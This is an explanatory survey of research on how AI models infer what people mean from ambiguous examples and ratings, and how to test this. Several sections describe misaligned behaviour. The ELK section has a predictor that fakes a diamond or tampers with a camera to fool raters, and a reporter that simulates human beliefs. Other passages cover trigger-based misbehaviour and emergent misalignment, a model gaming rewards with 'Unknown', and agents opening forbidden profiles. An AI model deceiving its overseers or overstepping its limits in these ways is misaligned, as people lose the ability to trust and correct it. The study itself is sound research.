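A 2022 experiment suggests that a model learns to handle ambiguity better if its practice examples are ambiguous. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that hadn't been trained on human feedback. Each prompt contained sentences labelled X or Y, and two features of each sentence could explain its label. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions an animal and an outdoor place. If that sentence and "The hiker is in the meadow" are both labelled X, the label must depend on the place.

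The six features formed three pairs. The researchers trained the model on two pairs and tested it on the third, repeating this until each pair had been the test pair once. Each training set had 272 prompts, 68 for each of four features, and each prompt contained 4 to 20 labelled sentences. Each test used 240 prompts.

Every sentence after the first had a 50% chance of separating the two possible rules. Both rules still fitted in one prompt out of eight after four sentences, but in only about one out of 500,000 after twenty. Training included cases where it was too early to know the rule, and also showed the model which rule turned out to be right.

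On all three unseen pairs, the fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, and it seemed to do better over the first eight sentences. It still did worse than an ideal learner.

A control group of models trained on the same kinds of sentences, but only one feature varied within each prompt. For instance, all the places might be indoors, while the subjects were sometimes people and sometimes animals. These models didn't improve at all, so familiarity with the format can't explain the gain. A model could succeed on the control prompts by finding whatever changed along with the labels, without having to choose between two rules.

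Tamkin and colleagues suggest that this may also be why text-davinci-002 did well. Its training data included instructions with a few examples attached, and some of these may have been ambiguous. They couldn't check, because OpenAI hadn't released the data. The sentences in their experiment came from templates and always had two candidate rules, so the results don't show how far the skill extends to messier requests.

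### Rewarding a list of interpretations

Chen and colleagues found that sampling a model repeatedly often fails to produce all the answers that fit. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Irina Saparina and Mirella Lapata used reinforcement learning to train a model to list several interpretations in one response, each with its own answer. Their training data contained the valid answers to each request but no interpretations or clarifying questions. Such data can come from several people answering the same question differently.

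The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous. A program pairs the model's answers with the reference answers in whichever way fits best, then adds up how similar the pairs are:

reward for an ambiguous request (*recall*) = total similarity / number of reference answers

reward for a clear request (*precision*) = total similarity / number of answers the model gave

Suppose three people continue the principal's first two placements, one by colour, one by shape and one by size. A model that lists colour and shape has a recall of 2/3. A model that lists all 64 sorts has a recall of 1, so rewarding recall alone would encourage long lists. Rewarding precision as well discourages them. If only one sort is right, a list of three that includes it has a precision of 1/3, while a list of all 64 has a precision of 1/64.

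Saparina and Lapata trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two datasets. One had 741 ambiguous and 5,727 clear questions about a passage. The other had 1,026 ambiguous and 2,380 clear requests for information from a database, which the model had to turn into queries. They repeated ambiguous examples until there were three for every clear one. They also tested the database model on 1,954 examples from a third dataset that it hadn't trained on. The table gives the percentage of ambiguous requests for which a model found every reference answer.

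| | Passages | Databases | Unfamiliar databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, only prompted | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Model with 235 billion parameters, only prompted (best version) | 50.4 | 18.3 | 38.2 |
| Small model, trained to imitate the reference answers | 20.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 |
| Small model, after reinforcement learning | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 |

Imitation worked well only on databases like those in training. On the passages, it taught the model to commit to a single answer.

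The trained model also scored higher than a method that asks clarifying questions. On the passage questions, its answers had a similarity of 83.0% to the reference answers, against 75.1% for the other method. This gap doesn't show that listing answers is better than asking, because the two methods used different underlying models and the clarifying questions went to a simulated user. On the database requests, the trained model found every answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 30.5% for an earlier method that wrote interpretations first and queries afterwards.

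The model's main weakness was clear questions about passages, where only 40.7% of its answers were right. The prompted small model had scored 40.6%, so the precision reward brought almost no improvement there.

The mix of training examples may be part of the reason. Suppose a model can't tell clear requests from ambiguous ones, which have two right answers. Listing two answers scores 1 on an ambiguous request and 1/2 on a clear one, while giving one right answer scores 1/2 and 1. With three ambiguous requests for each clear one, listing two answers averages 0.875 and giving one averages 0.625. In the original passage data, where 11% of questions were ambiguous, the averages would be 0.56 and 0.94. The mix developers choose therefore also determines which mistake the model makes when it is in doubt. Saparina and Lapata prefer too many interpretations where safety matters, because the right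 one is then usually on the list.

People judged that about 90% of the interpretations fitted the answers given with them, although no reward had depended on that. But because "Unknown" was an accepted answer to some of the training questions, the model learned to give it more often than necessary, sometimes with the interpretation "The question is ambiguous". That answer can earn a reward without helping the person who asked.

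### Changing what a model learns from the same data

Fine-tuning data can be ambiguous about which lesson the model should learn. If every answer in a dataset is in Spanish and in capital letters, a developer who wants the model to learn only the capitals has the same problem as a principal who meant "red" but showed only red round blocks.

The developer could rewrite the answers in English or add other examples that separate the two traits. Other methods, such as *concept ablation fine-tuning*, intervene on the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler method that works without editing the answers or intervening on the activations. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish", and then removes it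 when people use the model.

They tested this by training GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers in capitalised Spanish. Without the extra instruction, the model learned both traits and showed them on unrelated questions too. When it was told during training to answer in Spanish, it almost never used Spanish on those questions but still often used capitals. When it was told to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals. Suppressing Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, but this didn't happen with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

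Tan and colleagues think the instruction works because it makes the Spanish unsurprising. If the model has been told to speak Spanish, it can fit the answers without changing how it speaks in general. Two further tests support this explanation. An instruction that described the unwanted behaviour worked, but a very similar one that left out the description didn't. And when an instruction relied on a made-up fact, it worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

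The method is most useful against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general. Examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious". Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the general misbehaviour, while the model still learned to write insecure code. The same sentence worked on two other datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

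Trainers don't have to describe the unwanted lesson exactly. In another test, a model learned to misbehave only when the request contained a particular string of characters. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" prevented this without identifying the string. But the trainers still had to suspect that a trigger existed, so inoculation can't help with a candidate nobody has thought of.

The unwanted lesson may also remain in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied training data that led models to identify themselves as Adolf Hitler. After training with one inoculating instruction, no model did so without special instructions, but 90% did when the researchers restored that instruction. Misaligned answers fell from 11% to 2% without instructions, but rose to 13% under some other prompts. In a related test with a different inoculating instruction, even the prompt "Adopt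 a HHH LLM character", where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless, made misaligned answers more common.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when they produce activations closer to those produced by the training instruction. Similarity in activations predicted this effect better than similarity in wording. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes how to avoid leaving such triggers by replacing the instruction with an adapter, an add-on to the network that is removed after training. Users can't accidentally recreate the adapter with a prompt.

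### Predicting how far a lesson spreads

Several groups asked in 2026 whether developers could predict such side effects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then asked them about subjects such as cooking and home repairs. They found a regular relationship between the rates of unsafe answers:

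Φ⁻¹(rate in another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how quickly unsafe answers spread as the model learns to give them in the training subject. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. Lines fitted to four models also predicted the fifth, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery, where 1 would be perfect.

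Changing common training settings, such as the learning rate, mostly moved models along the line, so they spread the fault less only when they learned it less. Updating only the last three layers of a network changed the line's slope. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.37 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated the last three layers and 0.63 when they updated the first three.

A lower slope isn't always safer. If α is −1 in both cases and 84% of the medical answers are unsafe, the slopes of 0.63 and 0.37 give 36% and 26% unsafe answers about home repairs. If only 16% of the medical answers are unsafe, the same slopes give 5% and 9%. This fits the researchers' finding that updating later layers reduces the spread once a model has learned the behaviour well. Flattery, however, spread almost completely whichever layers they updated.

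*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports more optimistic results for ordinary settings, with only 2 of 12 open models consistently developing emergent misalignment. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the models' performance on the intended task. The curve partly explains why stopping early helped. With α at −1 and β at 0.63, lowering the unsafe rate in the training subject from 98% to 88% would lower it in other subjects from about 60% to 40%. That large reduction still leaves many unsafe answers, so the optimistic result probably also depends on the models and on how the researchers measured performance.

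How far a lesson spreads also depends on the situation in which the model learns it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that lessons spread less when the training instructions put the model in a role further from its usual assistant character. The finding held for four behaviours in two models, but it only ranks training situations and doesn't predict how far a lesson will spread. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict side effects from the training data before training begins. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, and its forecaster does well above chance.

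These forecasts help most when developers already know which bad lesson to look for. They help less when the bad lesson and the intended one produce the same behaviour on every test the developers run.

### When the labels fit two goals

Developers who want a model to do what people mean usually have someone rate its work. But high ratings are consistent with both the goal of doing what the principal meant and the goal of doing what the rater will score well. If the rater always recognises what the principal meant, ratings cannot distinguish between these goals.

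*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an example of this problem in which an AI called SmartVault protects a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. People judge the forecasts, and SmartVault carries out a plan whose forecast they like. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video would still look fine.

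To forecast a faked video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore want to train another part, the *reporter*, to use what the predictor represents to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would give the right answer every time:

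- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator have the same training loss, so the training data doesn't determine which one the developers get. If a complicated plan later fools the camera, the direct translator will answer "no" and the human simulator will answer "yes".

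The same could happen with the blocks. Suppose the principal wants the red blocks in A, and a rater checks each sort using a photograph taken from above. While every block has only one colour, putting the red blocks in A and making the photograph look right require the same sort. The two goals differ for a blue block with a red top. It belongs in B, but it looks red in the photograph, so the rater marks the AI down for putting it there.

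Unlike in earlier examples, a separating item can't settle which candidate is right here, because the rater's label is wrong on exactly the items that would separate the goals. More labels of this kind therefore either leave the two goals level or favour the wrong one. Suppose the AI allows for one rating in a hundred being a random slip. Each time the photograph fools the rater, the evidence favours "make the photograph look right" by 99 to 1, and after three such ratings by about 970,000 to 1. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about the reporter, since only the human simulator reproduces people's mistakes.

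A rater who is also the principal knows better than anyone whether they meant colour or shape. They can still be wrong about whether a particular block is red. They might also give a good score to a neat sort by size, even though they would have chosen a sort by colour had they seen both. Showing raters several labelled interpretations helps with this second problem, but not with mistakes about a block's colour.

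One reply is that the direct translator may be easier to learn. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, so translating its inferences might take less work than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible but don't rely on it. They wanted a method with no plausible way to fail, and the translation could be complicated if the predictor represents the world very differently from people. Their argument shows that training could produce the human simulator, but not how likely that is.

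Developers could also change the training to favour the direct translator, for example by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which a reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary without being honest. If simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating, this strategy is also simpler and faster than translating.

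Trainers can also set up cases where they know something the rater doesn't. If they painted the top of the block themselves, they can label it correctly, and that label counts against the wrong goal. The AmbiBench training was similar because the researchers had chosen the rule behind every prompt. This should help with deceptions that the trainers can invent, but a capable AI may find others, and it is unclear whether honesty learned on painted blocks would generalise to those.

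### Searching for the truth without labels

If people's labels are the problem, developers might try to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which looks for knowledge represented in a model's activations.

The method turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for each statement. Then it subtracts the average for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements, so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't dominate. Finally, it trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations and gives the probability that a statement is true. If the probe gives p⁺ to the "Yes" statement and p⁻ to the "No" statement, training minimises the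 average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second requires one of them to be near 0, so the probe can't give 50% to everything. The training uses no labels, so a rater's mistakes can't enter through them.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets. Across all models except one that had trained on most of those datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of each new one. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed about the same, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after.

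The method assumes that few features apart from truth would pass its test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions passes it perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the others, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

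For example, suppose the questions ask whether each of the eight blocks belongs in A. The loss only requires the probe to divide the questions into two groups, without specifying how. The probe could answer "yes" for the red blocks, the large blocks or any other group, so all 256 possible sets of answers have zero loss. The principal's first two placements alone had narrowed these to 64.

They also proved that any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers with the same loss, by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the answer should differ. The proof uses a corrected version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.

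The theorems don't show which feature a probe will find. A simple probe can't pick out every possible group from a model's activations, and it may find some groups more easily than others. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested probes on models including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The probes were supposed to work out whether film reviews were positive. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

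A more realistic test added a character called Alice, who gave her opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another test, the prompt explained that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The 50 probes in this test differed only in their random starting points. Almost half of them gave the same wrong answers as Alice on new texts about companies, though the probes did well on other subjects.

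These probes behaved rather like human simulators, because their outputs matched what somebody in the text believed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the first Alice test, the probes may instead have only detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end. In either case, the probes weren't tracking the truth about the reviews.

One response is to reduce the influence of obvious but distracting features, such as the added word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) does this by adjusting the activations separately within groups of similar examples. But we still can't tell whether the remaining feature is the truth or somebody's opinion.

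Burns had already argued in 2022 that only a few features in a model are likely to behave like truth, so people could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs could behave like truth.

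Even a fairly long list of candidates might be manageable, since ten questions that each eliminated half of those remaining would reduce 1,000 candidates to about one. Such questions are hard to find because the candidates must disagree on them and people must know the right answer. If one candidate is "what a careful human expert would believe", people may not know the answer to any question that separates it from the truth. Label-free methods could therefore reduce the number of trustworthy labels developers need, but nothing in these experiments suggests that developers could do without such labels.

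### Modelling what the rater believed

Another approach is to keep the ratings but interpret them in light of what the raters believed they saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters who watched videos of the hand sometimes gave it good scores when it was only in front of the ball, because that looked like a grasp. An AI that takes those scores at face value learns to put its hand in front of the ball. An AI that accounts for the raters' belief that they were seeing a grasp can learn that they value grasping.

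Lang and Forré describe each outcome by a list of features and assume that a person values each feature by some amount:

rating = sum over features of (how strongly the rater believes it is present × its value)

true worth = sum over features of (how strongly it is actually present × its value)

In the painted-block example, the rater gives a point because they believe a red block is in A. The AI should therefore credit the point to "a red block in A" and leave blue blocks with red tops out of A in future. A human simulator would be harmful as a reporter, but it is useful here because the AI can use it to work out what the rater believed and then correct for the mistake.

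Ratings can still leave the values ambiguous. Suppose the rater values red at r points and round at s points, and has only rated blocks they believed were both red and round, giving each 2 points. The AI then knows that r + s = 2, but not how much a red square block is worth. One rating of a block the rater believed was red and square would reveal r, and therefore s. The block doesn't have to be red and square, as long as the AI knows the rater believed it was.

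Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believes they have seen. Even mistaken ratings can then reveal the rater's values completely.

The calculation requires a correct account of what the rater believed, but nobody has a full list of the features people use. Lang and Forré show that an approximate account can be enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such an account from the internal features of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, so researchers still need to test whether this is practical.

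Ratings alone don't show what the rater believed. Someone who gives a good score to the painted block may have been fooled by the photograph, or may have noticed the blue sides and wanted the block in A anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann described the same problem in telling a person's values from their mistakes, and here too the AI needs other evidence. It could ask the rater what colour they thought the block was, or show them the block from the side and let them rate it again. If it assumes they were fooled, it may override something they wanted.

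## Testing whether the intended categories were recovered

Developers who train or prompt a model to recover which categories people meant usually test it by measuring its accuracy on new cases. This can mislead them, because a model can use the wrong categories and still get most new cases right.

### What the usual scores miss

Suppose the principal meant the blocks to be sorted by colour, but the model sorts them by shape. If the test contains only the red round and blue square blocks, the model scores 100%, because both rules put those four blocks in the same bins. On all eight blocks it scores 50%, because it gets the other four, which are separating items, wrong.

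With two bins, a model that follows the wrong rule scores 100% minus the percentage of separating items in the test. If only one test photograph in a hundred shows a tank in sunshine or an empty forest under cloud, a network that detects clouds scores 99%. So a test first needs separating items, and testers should report the score on them separately. An overall score of 50% could come from the shape rule or from tossing a coin, but the coin would get about two of the four separating blocks right, while the shape rule gets none.

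Accuracy also requires names for the groups. If a principal asks an AI to organise a pile and it returns "group 1" and "group 2", nobody can say which of them ought to be "red". Researchers therefore often compare pairs of items. The *Rand index* (RI) is the share of pairs on which two partitions agree, either because both put the two items together or because both keep them apart. Unrelated partitions agree on many pairs by chance, so Hubert and Arabie proposed a correction in 1985, which *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance* (2019) describes:

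adjusted Rand index = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

The expected RI is the average RI after randomly shuffling the items among groups of the same sizes. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) explains that a score of 1 then means the partitions are identical, 0 is the average for random partitions, and a negative score means the two partitions are less alike than random ones are on average.

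Eight blocks form 28 pairs. Sorting by colour puts 12 pairs together, six in each bin, and so does sorting by shape. Both rules put together the 4 pairs that differ only in size, and both keep apart the 8 pairs that differ in colour and shape. Therefore:

RI = (4 + 8) / 28 = 3/7

expected RI = (3/7)² + (4/7)² = 25/49

adjusted Rand index = (21/49 − 25/49) / (1 − 25/49) = −4/24 = −1/6

The table compares this with other sorts the model might produce when the principal meant "red blocks in A".

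| What the model puts in A | Accuracy on the four blocks where colour and shape agree | Accuracy on all eight | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red blocks | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Round blocks | 100% | 50% | −1/6 |
| Blocks with at least two of the features large, red and round | 100% | 75% | 1/8 |
| Every block | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Blue blocks | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The last row shows why the index can't always replace accuracy. The index ignores which group went into which bin. This is fine for unlabelled piles, but not if the contents of bin A are going to a customer.

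The exact size of a negative score means little because it depends on the number of blocks and on what counts as a random partition. With ten copies of each block, the score for sorting by shape would be about −0.01 instead of −1/6. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) describes several ways to define a random partition, and comparing the intended sort with all 4,140 partitions of the original blocks would give −0.25.

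### Building ambiguity into the test

Researchers can design a test with plenty of separating items. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) describes Clevr-4, an image set like a larger version of the blocks. The images can be grouped by texture, shape, colour or number of objects, with ten categories in each grouping. The four groupings are almost statistically independent, so knowing an image's colour hardly helps to predict its shape. Suppose a principal wanted the images grouped by colour, but gave examples that happened to pair each colour with a different shape. A model that grouped the remaining images by shape would put only about one in ten where the principal wanted it.

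AmbiBench, the 2022 benchmark discussed earlier, controls the ambiguity one sentence at a time. In one test, Tamkin and colleagues showed people and models two labelled sentences, such as "The hawk is in the canyon", labelled X, and "The director is in the museum", labelled Y. The labels could depend on whether the subject was an animal or a human, or on whether the place was outdoors or indoors. The third sentence, such as "The hiker is in the meadow", put a human outdoors, so its correct label depended on which rule was intended.

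When the instruction didn't name the category, the two examples didn't determine the answer, so people and many models scored about 50%, as expected. But people were right every time when the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation such as "is not". They apparently found negation so noticeable that they assumed it was the rule, though only eight or nine people answered for each feature. When the instruction did name the category, people made no errors on five of the six features. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close to that, and most other models did poorly.

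In another test, 96 people and several models each went through 20 sentences, guessing each label before seeing the right one. Tamkin and colleagues compared both groups with an ideal learner that guesses at random until the examples determine the rule and is always right afterwards. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the people, but every model did much worse than the ideal learner. The researchers warn against calling the best model's performance superhuman, because the participants were one sample of online workers who may have got tired or distracted.

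The ideal learner's score shows how accurate a model could be with the evidence it has, which the model's accuracy alone does not. After two examples, the ideal learner would be right 75% of the time, so a model with that score at that point hasn't failed. The ideal score could be higher, because half of the sentences get the same label under both rules, and a learner that used this fact would be right 88% of the time at the same point.

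The same method works on more practical requests. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two example commands that create online storage for an employee. Both employees had Japanese names and both commands put the storage in Japan, so the person could have meant "always use Japan" or "use a region that matches the name". Testing only Japanese names would not show which rule the model had inferred, because both rules choose Japan. For new employees with other kinds of names, the model sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region. It switched region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding an example that used Japan for a name of the same origin as the new employee's almost eliminated the switching.

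### Asking for the rule

Testers can also ask the model which rule it is using. Tamkin and colleagues did this after the 20 sentences, and models that had sorted well often couldn't name the category. The models did best at naming religious leaders and proper nouns.

A later study had solvers state the rule on a much larger scale. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside". ConceptARC is related to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known test of AI reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid.

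In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. They presented each grid as a table of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. They then judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still worked on the examples, or wrong.

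In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the objects by size, broke ties using the digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least common digits and picked the second smallest, which happened to be right.

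The table covers the answers that were correct. People saw the puzzles as pictures.

| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule that worked | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

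The model o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

The human figure is uncertain because many people gave unclear rules or none. It rises to 9% if the unclassified answers are excluded, and to 26% if they are all counted as unintended or wrong. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. Classifying rules also takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of a sample. All three models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

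In the same data, checking the one test grid caught fewer than half of the unintended rules that worked on the examples. Across all 480 tasks, o3 gave about 137 such rules, about 76 with a correct grid and 61 with an incorrect one.

Accuracy can also understate how often a model recovers the intended rule. When the models saw pictures instead of digits, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks. It often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. A principal would need to fix these errors differently from a misunderstanding, since more examples of the rule wouldn't help.

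Another way to detect a shortcut is to change something that shouldn't matter. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "#" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a newer model. Over two runs, its accuracy was 77% and 81% with digits but 63% and 67% with symbols. Nothing else in the puzzles changed, so the model had apparently come to depend on the digits. The researchers call this result preliminary.

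### More test items for each rule

If one test grid catches fewer than half of the unintended rules, using more grids should catch more of them. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of eight open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of tasks, but all ten on only 23%.

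A model that either knew the right rule or had no idea would solve all ten grids or none. Partial scores suggest that the model used a rule that matches the intended one on only some grids. They can also come from slips, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. A model that always knew the rule but slipped on one grid in ten would solve all ten only 35% of the time. The 23% therefore doesn't measure how often the model found the rule. To measure that, a tester would also need to ask the model for the rule.

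Faulty tasks are another possible explanation. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed every task by hand, found that 6.2% were inconsistent or ambiguous, and corrected them. In 69% of the tasks, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model, so most of the tasks seem solvable.

The researchers trained a small network from scratch on the tasks. With three examples per task, it solved all ten test grids on 2% of tasks. With 24 examples, it did so on 58%, more than any of the large models had achieved with three. More examples rule out more unintended rules, but they also give the network more training data.

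### Requirements nobody mentioned

Unlike puzzle designers, who choose examples that are supposed to settle the rule, people who assign real tasks often leave out something important, such as a folder that nobody may open. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents handle such gaps in 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a sales report. Each task has one complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

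A run is complete if the agent produces the required result by the required steps, and compliant if the log contains no forbidden action. A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant. Scoring always uses the full version of the task, even when the agent saw a different version.

| What the agent was told | Complete | Compliant | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
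| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average, unclear constraints lowered compliance by 73.0 percentage points but completion by only 2.1, so a principal who looked only at the finished work would hardly notice a difference.

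It is debatable whether agents should lose marks for breaking rules they were never given. In one task, the agent must find meeting times. Under the complete request, it may not open protected profiles. The version with missing constraints omits this ban and the warnings in the tool descriptions, and adds an instruction to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful. An agent that opens the "readiness profile" is following its instructions, but the run counts as non-compliant.

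One reason to score this way is that the principal may suffer the same harm whether or not they mentioned the ban. The scores show how much harm an omission can cause, and Huang and colleagues sensibly advise users to state permitted actions first. Agents should also be able to infer some restrictions, such as a ban on exporting passwords.

The 4.7% figure is a poor measure of how well agents infer what a principal meant, because in cases like the meeting the evidence favoured the wrong answer. The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat better measure. For the meeting, it still bans clearly secret material, but it also describes the restricted tools as part of the normal submission process. Giving the altered requests to people would show how many of the unstated rules a careful assistant could have worked out.

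Tasks with missing goals raise a similar problem. In one, the request names a file without saying what to do with it, and the expected answer is the number of lines. The right response is to ask, but agents received no reply, so asking and waiting counted as incomplete.

Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of asking questions by giving each run that asked one the average score from the complete version. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. A missing goal is easier for an agent to detect than a missing constraint.

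### A test protocol

These studies suggest how to run a test on the blocks or on a real sorting job.

The tester should write down where every test item belongs before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise, the tester can easily find a rule afterwards that makes the answers look right or wrong. If the principal would accept either of two ways of sorting the items, the answer key should include both.

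The next step is to check that people recover the intended answer from the same evidence. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people in two experiments. In the larger experiment, the share of people who solved a puzzle on the first attempt ranged from 12% to 98%. People often made the same mistake. On one puzzle about completing a pattern, 54 people gave the intended answer, but more people gave one of three wrong answers. If most people agree on another answer, the examples probably convey a different rule from the one the tester intended, and the tester should change the examples or drop the item.

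For each rival rule the tester can think of, the test needs items that would go in different bins under that rule and the intended one. A model that guesses between two bins has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five such items right, so a few for each rival are enough to make passing by luck unlikely.

It also helps to run the test without the principal's evidence. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through a job and told models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 95% of its responses in a shopping simulation, 81% in a household one and 37% in a science one. If a model sorts the blocks by colour before the principal has placed any, sorting them by colour afterwards is weak evidence that it learned anything from the principal.

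The tester should also ask for the rule, but only after the sorting is done or in a separate thread, as Dai and colleagues did. Asking first can change the result, as listing properties did in the number game.

A tester can check whether the model considers how the principal chose the evidence by varying the speaker, as Build What I Mean did. The tester could present the same red round block as a random pick from all eight blocks, then as a random draw from the category, and then as a teacher's example. The model should favour "red and round" more strongly in each successive case.

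Finally, the tester should repeat every run. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek's V4 Flash model succeeded at least once in three tries on 39.9% of the tasks with missing or ambiguous information, but succeeded all three times on only 11.0%. Repetition can also change which system looks best, since the Codex harness had the highest rate of succeeding at least once, but NullClaw had the highest rate of succeeding every time. When Beger and colleagues ran a sample of puzzles three times, the overall percentages barely changed, but each model's rule stayed in the same class on only about 55% of the puzzles. One run can therefore support a claim about a model's average, but not about what it does on a particular task.

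### What a test cannot settle

Even a model that passes all of these tests may not be using the rule it states. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples that restate the task before each action. They then switched the task partway through. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the old task required.

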